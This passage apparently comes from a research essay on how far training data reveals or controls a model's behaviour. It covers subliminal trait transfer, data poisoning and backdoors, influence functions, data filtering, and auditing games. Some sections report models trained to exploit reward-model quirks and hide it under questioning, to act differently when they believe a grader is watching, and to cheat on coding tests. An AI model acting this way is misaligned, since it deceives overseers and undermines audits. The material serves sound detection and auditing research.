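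The bank should also look for test cases that have leaked into the training data. Suppose it tests the model on 10,000 applications, and 1,000 of them are also in the training data. If the model has memorised those and gets 80% of the others right, it scores 82%, and the bank slightly overestimates its accuracy. Software can find the overlap by comparing the two files. All of these checks would be much harder with only the weights.

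The records also leave out the applicants the bank turned away, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Someone who has only the file may miss this gap, but anyone who knows how the bank collected its records will notice it at once.

A language model's training text is far too long to read, so developers search it with software. An index records where each word occurs and lets them find every copy of a known passage. To find text on a subject that has no fixed wording, they use lists of technical terms, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biological weapons, or small classifiers, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine. People can also read random samples, but this works only for common problems. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor in their largest model by planting 250 documents in its training text. Someone who read 10,000 random passages from that text, each as long as a planted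 document, would have about a 1.6% chance of coming across any of the 250.

Automatic tools are good at recognising openly harmful text. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, and GPT-4o instructed to score harm. Both flagged 76% to 99% of the examples in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

### Harmful effects without harmful content

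The same study shows what these tools miss. It fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, ranging from small slips to nonsense. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong maths, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most wrong maths.

They then tried something closer to an ordinary update and changed one fact at a time, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. For each of 12 facts, they had a model write two datasets that asserted the same falsehood. For one, they told the model to state the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story about a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training. The dataset written without the story caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on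 one set of test questions and for 11 of them on another. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, and GPT-4o at most 1.2%. A fact-checker would have flagged far more, since the falsehoods are stated openly, but would not have known how much misalignment they would cause.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the trained model still represented the true fact as true while stating the false one. They measured this with a probe, which an inspector who has only the text cannot do. The more strongly the model still represented the true fact as true, the more misaligned it was, with a correlation of 0.96 across the facts in the no-story datasets, leaving out one outlier.

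### A preference passed on through paraphrases

Someone reading the training data can find a false statement in it, but may not find signs of a trait passed on by subliminal learning. This happens when a model trained on another model's output picks up one of that model's traits from data unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and others first reported it in 2025. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the same model trained on those lists then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

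A list of numbers is hard to judge by reading, but Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary sentences whose meaning they could check. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both the teacher, which writes the training data, and the student, which learns from it. They told the teacher that it loved a particular animal and thought about that animal all the time, then asked it to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work.

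The researchers had another model score how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning, from 0 to 1, and discarded those scoring 0.95 or below. They also removed refusals, comments about the task and any paraphrase with a word connected to the animal. For the two animals with the strongest effects, a third model rechecked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

Gisler and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases by a teacher that had no instructions about animals. In another experiment, the original sentences disparaged the animal the teacher loved, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the animal than the comparison copy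 did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Disparaging sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Anyone reading 10,000 insults to dolphins would expect a model trained on them to like dolphins less, if it changed at all. Mentioning the animal does not explain the result, because the same insults paraphrased by the neutral teacher had no significant effect. The insults were not noticeably softened either, as checks found softened or reversed meaning in 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases about dolphins and 0.1% of those about eagles. A search for telltale words in the unrelated paraphrases found that the dolphin-loving teacher had used "wave" five times and the neutral teacher once, but each use fitted its sentence, as in "sound wave".

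The study covers one small model and only preferences for animals, and the effect was strong for two of the five animals. The filters were language models, and no person systematically checked the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. The researchers did not look for the mechanism. However, Cloud and others had already transmitted broad misalignment through lists of numbers, so the phenomenon is not limited to harmless preferences. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a sentiment planted in fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

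### How faint signals add up

A proof by Cloud and others gives part of the explanation. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough gradient update on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account that also covers data no teacher wrote. They start with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and an instruction such as "reply in Spanish". A method they call logit-linear selection gives each pair a score:

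score = log(preferred ÷ rejected, with the instruction) − log(preferred ÷ rejected, without it)

Here "preferred" and "rejected" stand for the probabilities a model gives the two answers. If the preferred answer is three times as probable as the rejected one with the instruction and twice as probable without it, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs. None of them contains any Spanish, but a model trained on them replies in Spanish without the instruction. This can work even when the trained model comes from a different family than the scoring model.

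Aden-Ali and colleagues treat each example as a small push on the model. Most examples have nothing to do with Spanish, but they still push the model slightly towards or away from it, and the selected ones nearly all push the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each selected example pushes by 0.02 in the chosen direction, plus a random push of about 1. Over 100 examples, the steady part adds up to 2 and the random part to about 10, which hides the steady part. Over 25,000 examples, the steady part adds up to 500 and the random part to only about 158.

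Syla and Li (2026) point out in lecture notes of the same title that people commonly inspect a dataset by reading individual examples, or by giving a small batch of them to a language model and asking what traits the examples express. Someone who read 100 of these examples, however carefully, would miss the effect because it is a property of the whole collection.

### Reading data through a model

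How training text changes a model depends on how the model processes it, so several groups have used models to measure data. In 2025 Runjin Chen and others proposed screening training data with persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that goes with a trait such as dishonesty. Researchers find it by comparing the activity when the model shows the trait with the activity when it does not. They then run training examples through the model before any fine-tuning and measure how far the activity lies along that direction. In two dimensions, if the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an example produces activity of (3, 1), the example's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Chen and others found that when fine-tuning moves a model farther along such a vector, the model tends to show the trait more.

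Villegas-Suarez and colleagues applied eight persona vectors to their false-fact datasets and detected falsehood that the content filters had missed. The false datasets scored higher than matching true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the datasets written with a story scored about the same as those written without one, so the scores did not show which version would do more damage.

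They were also hard to turn into a pass mark. The researchers used a smaller model to score 20 datasets of wrong answers. Within each subject, the dishonesty score generally rose as the answers became more wrong (typical rank correlation 0.80). Across all subjects, it barely correlated with how misaligned the trained models became (0.05), although the machiavellianism score correlated much more strongly (0.78). The method also covers only traits that somebody has thought to include.

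Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's internal activity over the training examples and add the result to its activity while it answers test questions. This imitates the effect of training in about a fifth of the computing time. They tested the method on four datasets that looked harmless, although training on them changed how often Qwen3-14B named a particular favourite.

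| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge detected nothing in any of the four. The forecast got the direction of the change right for three of them, though it badly underestimated the change for Reagan, and it was completely wrong about New York. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. An inspector who did not know the outcome might do worse, and would also have to think of asking about pandas.

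A model can contain information about data that prompting it does not reveal. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, measured the probability that a model with only pretraining assigns to lists of numbers placed after a suitable header. These probabilities distinguished lists written by a model told to love owls from lists written by a model told to love trains. Asking models to classify the lists worked far less well, even with the model that had written them.

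### Recovering the hidden instruction

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that can search for a hidden instruction behind a dataset without a list of suspected traits. Hu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, if a teacher wrote the dataset under a hidden instruction, no other instruction helps the model predict the data better than the hidden one does. An inspector can therefore look for the text that most improves the model's predictions when used in place of the instruction.

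There are too many possible texts to try them all, so SALVE first puts 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the words of an instruction would go. It improves them by gradient updates while the model's weights stay fixed, then prompts the model to write out its instructions in words. The model often gives a bland answer such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each round, it tries up to 64 continuations, measures how well the model predicts 256 training examples with each, and keeps the best four.

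On number lists written by teacher models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE's description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One description of the cat data mentioned "a profound love for cats". Seven methods that search for a text without having the model put anything into words never named the animal. An earlier method that does include this step succeeded 17 times, so the step seems to matter more than how SALVE searches. When Hu and colleagues mixed ordinary numbers into the data, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same proportion of teacher-written lists at which training began to change the student model's preference.

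SALVE did much worse when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal activity instead of by instruction. It named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, a description naming the animal was among the candidates, but the search selected a different one that fit the data better. A short text cannot express everything that training can do to a model, and in these cases there was no original instruction to recover.

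The researchers also used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 pairs from a real preference dataset of 740,000, so that models trained on them would become either sycophantic or malicious. They gave SALVE's descriptions to an AI auditor, which made five guesses about what each dataset would do. The guesses included the right trait 62% of the time for sycophancy and 74% for malice, and almost never for randomly chosen pairs. Some descriptions were misleading. One run on the sycophancy data produced an instruction to say mean things, and another included a warning about being judgmental about carbs.

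Hu and colleagues built each of these datasets to contain a trait. Someone inspecting ordinary data would not know whether it contained one, and would have to decide whether an odd sentence about carbohydrates was a sign of one.

### What an inspector needs besides the data

To find hidden traits, an inspector needs at least a model to read the data with, preferably the one that will learn from them, and must also know how training will proceed. In Hu and colleagues' study, two Llama models hardly picked up the teacher's preference with the usual fine-tuning method, although SALVE could recover it from the data. The models did pick it up when the researchers adjusted only the weights that represent individual tokens. The same file can therefore be nearly harmless under one choice of c in the formula weights = A(D, c, s) but not under another.

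Knowing where the data came from may help more than reading them. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced a dataset and testing that model directly. If the bank buys paraphrased customer letters, it could question the supplier's model about its preferences, though it would again find only what it thought to ask about.

Several datasets from the same source can reveal a trait that nobody suspected. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks that the same teacher has written, and compare how the weights change. Each task changes the skills it needs by a different amount, while the teacher's trait should affect every copy about equally. For changes that vary independently, their estimate amounts to:

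weight given to a direction = average change ÷ variance of the change across datasets

Suppose training on five datasets moves a model's weights by 8, 2, 14, 5 and 11 along one direction, and by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 along another. The method scores each direction by dividing its average by its variance, so the first scores 8 ÷ 18, or about 0.44, and the second scores 1 ÷ 0.004, or 250, even though the first has the larger average. Strengthening the direction the method found made a model bring up the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. But the method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so someone still has to work out what that direction does. It also requires a training run for each dataset, and it examines the resulting changes to the weights.

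That reverses Pope's comparison for such traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a hidden preference for a particular word shows up in the trained student but not in screening before training. In one test, the preferred word was among the top five candidates for all 32 students, although the same approach did not capture a hidden behaviour.

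*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) points out that someone could notice a trait in a model's behaviour, correctly trace it to the training examples that caused it, and still not see how the two are related.

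## Tracing an output back to its training data

Data attribution starts with something a trained model did and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. An inspector who reads training data works in the opposite direction, trying to predict a model's behaviour from the examples. Pope was relying on attribution tools when he wrote that developers can find the examples behind a harmful behaviour.

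"Contributed" usually has a precise meaning here. If the bank's model gives an applicant a low score, the contribution of any past loan is the difference that leaving it out of the training data would have made to that score:

effect of example z = f(A(D, c, s), x) − f(A(D without z, c, s), x)

The bank could measure a record's effect on the scores by leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the record, training the model again and comparing the scores. Doing so for all 200,000 records would take 139 days at a minute per training run. Retraining a leading language model once per example would cost far too much.

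### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. Frank Hampel introduced the idea to statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. It works out what would happen if one example counted very slightly more in training, then assumes that bigger changes have proportionally bigger effects. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give a formula that comes to this:

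influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's error on example z at the trained weights, which shows how strongly z pulls on each weight and in which direction. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average error over all the data curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts it into a change in the weights. This change is smaller where the curve is steep, because the rest of the data constrain the weights more. ∇f then converts the change in the weights into a change in the output. The minus sign is there because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the error. Each of the N examples counts for 1/N of the average error, so multiplying z's influence by −1/N estimates the effect of leaving z out.

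The simplest model has one weight, which it outputs as its prediction for every input. Suppose it trains on the numbers 1, 3 and 8, and its error on each is half the squared difference. The best prediction is then the mean, 4. The gradient of the error on the 8 is 4 − 8 = −4. H is 1, because the gradient increases by 1 for each unit increase in the prediction, and ∇f is 1, because the output is the weight itself. The influence of the 8 is therefore 4. Multiplying by −1/3 gives −1.33, so the formula predicts that the mean without the 8 would be about 2.67, whereas the actual mean of 1 and 3 is 2.

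The estimate is too low because the mean falls faster as the 8 loses weight, while the formula uses the initial rate throughout. Removing the first tenth of the 8's weight lowers the mean by 0.14, but removing the last tenth lowers it by 0.29, since by then the other two numbers make up nearly all of the total weight. With a mean of 200,000 numbers, the same error would understate the effect by only one part in 200,000.

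The formula has more serious problems with neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights, but many settings may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the weights settle. The Hessian is also enormous, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights.

The main methods avoid computing the full Hessian table in different ways. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues adapted for language models, treats each layer of the network separately and builds that layer's part of the table from two much smaller tables. *TRAK* (2023) compresses each training example's gradient into a short list of numbers and can average results over several models. The crudest method drops the Hessian and checks whether the example's gradient points in the same direction as the output's.

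### Influence in large language models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. In one case, a user tells an AI assistant that the experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning.

For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal, apparently lonely, pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For the smallest model, the top passages included one about bishops in colonial America and one about Israeli coalition politics. Both shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's answer but were unrelated to its subject. The influential text seemed to resemble the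 answer in meaning for larger models and in wording for smaller ones.

No single passage had much influence on an output. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight outputs the researchers plotted, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to a rise of about 10%. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, and the rest was spread over many others. The researchers concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples.

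They did not check any of this by retraining. They compared their estimates with something easier to work out, how the finished model would change if nudged to fit a passage better while staying close to its current state. They also searched only a fraction of the training text and left out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

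### Working backwards through a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* avoids most of these approximations by calculating the influence exactly for one training run. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it estimates how that model would have turned out with different data, rather than how newly trained models would turn out on average.

The method works backward through the training run, from the last update to the first. At each update, it calculates how counting each example in the batch slightly more would have changed the final output, accounting for all later updates. It then adds up each example's contributions. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared its actual errors with those the method predicted. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means a perfect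 match in order, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

The predictions were less accurate when 20% of the data was removed, for the same reason that the formula gave 2.67 instead of 2. The other drawback is that explaining a single output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the computing needed to explain many outputs by retracing the run for weighted mixtures of the outputs and estimating the individual scores from the results.

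Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried the method on pretraining. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tested them on 200 problems of a kind absent from the training data, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Retracing the whole run failed because the numbers involved grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each of the 30,518 steps. This compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and nearly half of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced usable scores, but their correlation with the results of real retraining was only about 0.2, which could have been chance. The method was accurate over stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99, but people usually ask about the whole of training.

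### Finding matching text

A much faster way to connect an output with training data is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the open OLMo models, whose entire training data is public. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. The search is this fast because the developers indexed the text in advance, with an entry for every position where a passage could begin, sorted as in a dictionary. The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those that are long and made of uncommon words, and shows up to ten source documents for each.

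When a model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the web pages that contain the phrase and judge whether to trust them. In another case, a model correctly solved a competition math problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as a cause. The model might have written the same sentence without the matching document, perhaps because it had learned the fact from hundreds of others. A document may also influence the output without sharing a phrase with it, as with Hal's plea to the crew.

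### What a perfect attribution would leave out

Even if someone could calculate the exact effect of leaving out any example, the scores would not describe the computation that uses the examples. The two loan models show why, because they fit the same records with different weights on years in the job and years at the address. An applicant with ten years in one job who had just moved house got 6 points from one model and 2 from the other.

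Suppose that leaving out one record lowers the sum of the weights from 1 to 0.98. Training moves both weights equally, so each falls by 0.01, and the applicant's score falls by 0.1 in both models, to 5.9 in one and 1.9 in the other. Leaving out any other record would also change both scores by the same amount. A perfect attribution would therefore assign each record the same influence in both models, although one relies mainly on the job and the other mainly on the address. That difference comes from the starting weights, not from any record.

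Scores for single examples can also miss what the examples do together. If a thousand documents give the date of the Space Needle, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero, yet removing them all might remove the fact. Lee and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic models, where blocks of text with worked examples had scores that averaged about zero because some helped and others hurt. But when the researchers removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of text at random. This may be partly because the worked examples had the same format as the test. The individual scores were still useful, since the kinds of text that appeared most often among the extreme scores were also the ones whose removal did the most damage.

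The scores also depend on the run. In Lee and colleagues' models, the ranking of individual blocks for one run was almost unrelated to their ranking with another seed, batch size or learning rule, with correlations of at most 0.09, although largely the same kinds of text were influential. *f-INE* (2025) shows that standard methods can give an example a high score if training reaches it early and a much lower one if training reaches it late. Averaging over runs helps, but it can hide an example's influence because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, an example may change the spread of results without changing the mean. For example, if every run would have approved an applicant with a probability of 0.6, and adding one record makes half the runs give 0.3 and the other half 0.9, the record's average effect is zero.

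### Removing the examples behind a behaviour

A defender of control through data could reply that developers can correct a model's answers without knowing how it computes them, just as a food company can recall a bad batch without knowing how the bacteria in it make people ill. If attribution finds the harmful training examples, developers can remove them, retrain the model and check that the behaviour has gone.

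Tracing an output to its training data works for simple planted errors. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes models trained on false facts, such as that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The models repeated the falsehoods less often after being retrained without the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* is a better test because it traced a fault that nobody had planted. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had led OLMo 2 7B, an open model, to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, but only when the requests came with a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the two answers in each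 pair matched that measurement. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%, and removing all data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers reduced it by 84%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge. The researchers achieved these reductions without explaining how the model decides whether to refuse, which is good evidence for the defender's reply.

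The training data that a method identifies as influential depends on what the developer asks it to trace. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answered a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon. When they traced the answer's exact words, the influential topics included tax relief and food. When they traced a direction in the model's internal activity associated with evil, the topics were oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. They also used such a direction to choose the safest 5% of a real collection of conversations. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole collection, and scored 0.8 out of 100 for evil, compared with 2.3 for the other model.

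The results are weaker when nearly all the data have the same effect. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to other questions about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence lowered this to 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made hardly any difference. The influence scores therefore did identify the examples that mattered more, but removing those examples left most of the misalignment in place, since training on a random 5% of the advice was enough to produce as much misalignment as the whole dataset.

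Scores were fairly similar across seeds in this study, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, perhaps because every run started from the same pretrained model. Scores often differed between models, and some of the correlations were negative on two of the three subjects. Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some advice did more damage. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

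Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives the most reason for scepticism. They first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to pick 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| Method of choosing | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
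| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge, which just read the examples, did best, and the influence function did only slightly better than chance. When harmful examples are recognizable as harmful, reading them may work better than tracing their influence.

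Rosser and Lee then studied ordinary habits of OLMo 3 7B after fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an argument, using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the use of bold. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, where removing the right examples weakened the habit.

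Training only on coding problems also produced most of these habits, though some were weaker and refusals did not increase. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to act as an assistant, with these habits, in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings out this behavior. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model that had skipped the earlier stage, which fits their explanation, though their experiment was a small-scale imitation of the real process, with about 1% of the usual fine-tuning data. If they are right, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't remove such habits by editing its own data, because the examples behind them are in the other developer's dataset.

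## What auditors and regulators gain from access to data

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has at least its own part of the training data, but auditors and regulators start with none. They get only what the developer agrees to show them or what the law requires it to show, so they have to decide what is worth asking for.

### What to ask a developer for

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things a developer could give an auditor access to: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model. They think an auditor can learn some things from the data, such as whether it underrepresents a group of people. But they consider data alone typically insufficient for a rigorous audit because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, a problem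 known as underspecification. For the same reason, they expect developers to get around most strict rules about what a dataset must contain.

The training procedure has the same weakness, though it can reveal bad choices that the data would not. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed weighted reactions, such as the angry face, five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. The weighting belongs to c in the formula weights = A(D, c, s), so nobody could have found it by reading the posts.

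An auditor who tests the trained model avoids underspecification, because that is the model people will use. Cen and Alur therefore set black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, as the minimum for any audit. A regulator could test the bank's model this way without seeing its records or its weights. Black-box testing costs little, works for any design and protects trade secrets. But it reveals nothing about the developer's intentions or working practices, so Cen and Alur think auditors often need more access.

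They also argue that AI suits such tests better than people do, because hiring managers can misstate their preferences to an auditor, whereas an AI system's test results are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That guarantee now looks doubtful, because Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed about its grader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

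*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes two other objections to black-box tests, in which auditors can only query the system. Queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can rule faults out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. The paper therefore recommends two more kinds of access. White-box access covers the weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

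Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access adds with an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with access to the model's internal activity can also check whether a classifier can use that activity to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the model has nothing to base such pandering on. However, a capable model would probably represent the difference anyway because it understood what the user wrote, so this test may seldom rule out pandering.

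Auditors can also use data to decide what to test and to trace a problem to its source. For example, an auditor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers came mostly from one group knows which biases to look for. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and they could not have found it from model weights. On this view, an auditor uses the data to form hypotheses and then tests them on the model.

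Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and a few customers use this to remove its safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that reads the customer's dataset to decide what to ask the model from before and after the fine-tuning. This exposed even some attacks that hid their content in a cipher. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, the auditor caught 50% of harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, it would flag about 50 of those and 99 harmless ones. It would miss the other 50 harmful jobs even though it had seen every example the customers used.

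### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score outputs in reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then tested whether four teams of auditors could find out what was wrong with it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in three stages. First, they trained it on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for answers that end with a film recommendation. Next, they trained it to prefer responses that exploited these quirks, leaving out five of them. The model came to exploit those five more too. It had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and used the documents to work out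 how. In the last stage, they trained it to resist questioning. An AI interrogator had easily obtained confessions before this stage, but afterwards the confession rate was close to zero, even when the interrogator already knew the secret.

In the original game, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. All three had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The result is evidence for giving auditors more access, and is often cited as such, but one losing team is a small sample. Because the winning teams had both weights and data, we also can't tell from their success how much the data contributed.

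A follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), describes an AI investigator that played the same game many times. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internal activity and a search engine that searched the training data by meaning. The researchers had used this game to develop the investigator, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models.

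Searching the data helped more in the game than it usually would. An auditor who noticed the model recommending films for no reason could search for film recommendations and find a document that plainly described the quirk. Ordinary training data rarely include such an explanation. No document described the reward signal behind OpenAI's goblins, for example, and a search would have found even less in the paraphrases that passed on a love of dolphins.

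### Auditing without the data

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 40,000 documents that described it and others on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator, usually with one extra tool, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

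None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, so the results indicate how far an auditor can get without that data. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read the audited model's internal activity helped less.

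The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell which success rate to expect.

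In one case, the investigator succeeded by recovering a little of the missing data. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which ordinary questioning rarely exposed. But when a tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in the training conversations had. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but missed its significance. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool detected activity connected with the format of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. More data would not necessarily have helped an auditor who reasoned like this.

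Training data can also lead an auditor to expect too much. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in an experiment. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour it was trained to show on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and exceed the original Qwen3-14B's rate by over 20 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed. An auditor who had read the training data of the other six would have known what the data were meant to teach but overestimated how well the models had learned it.

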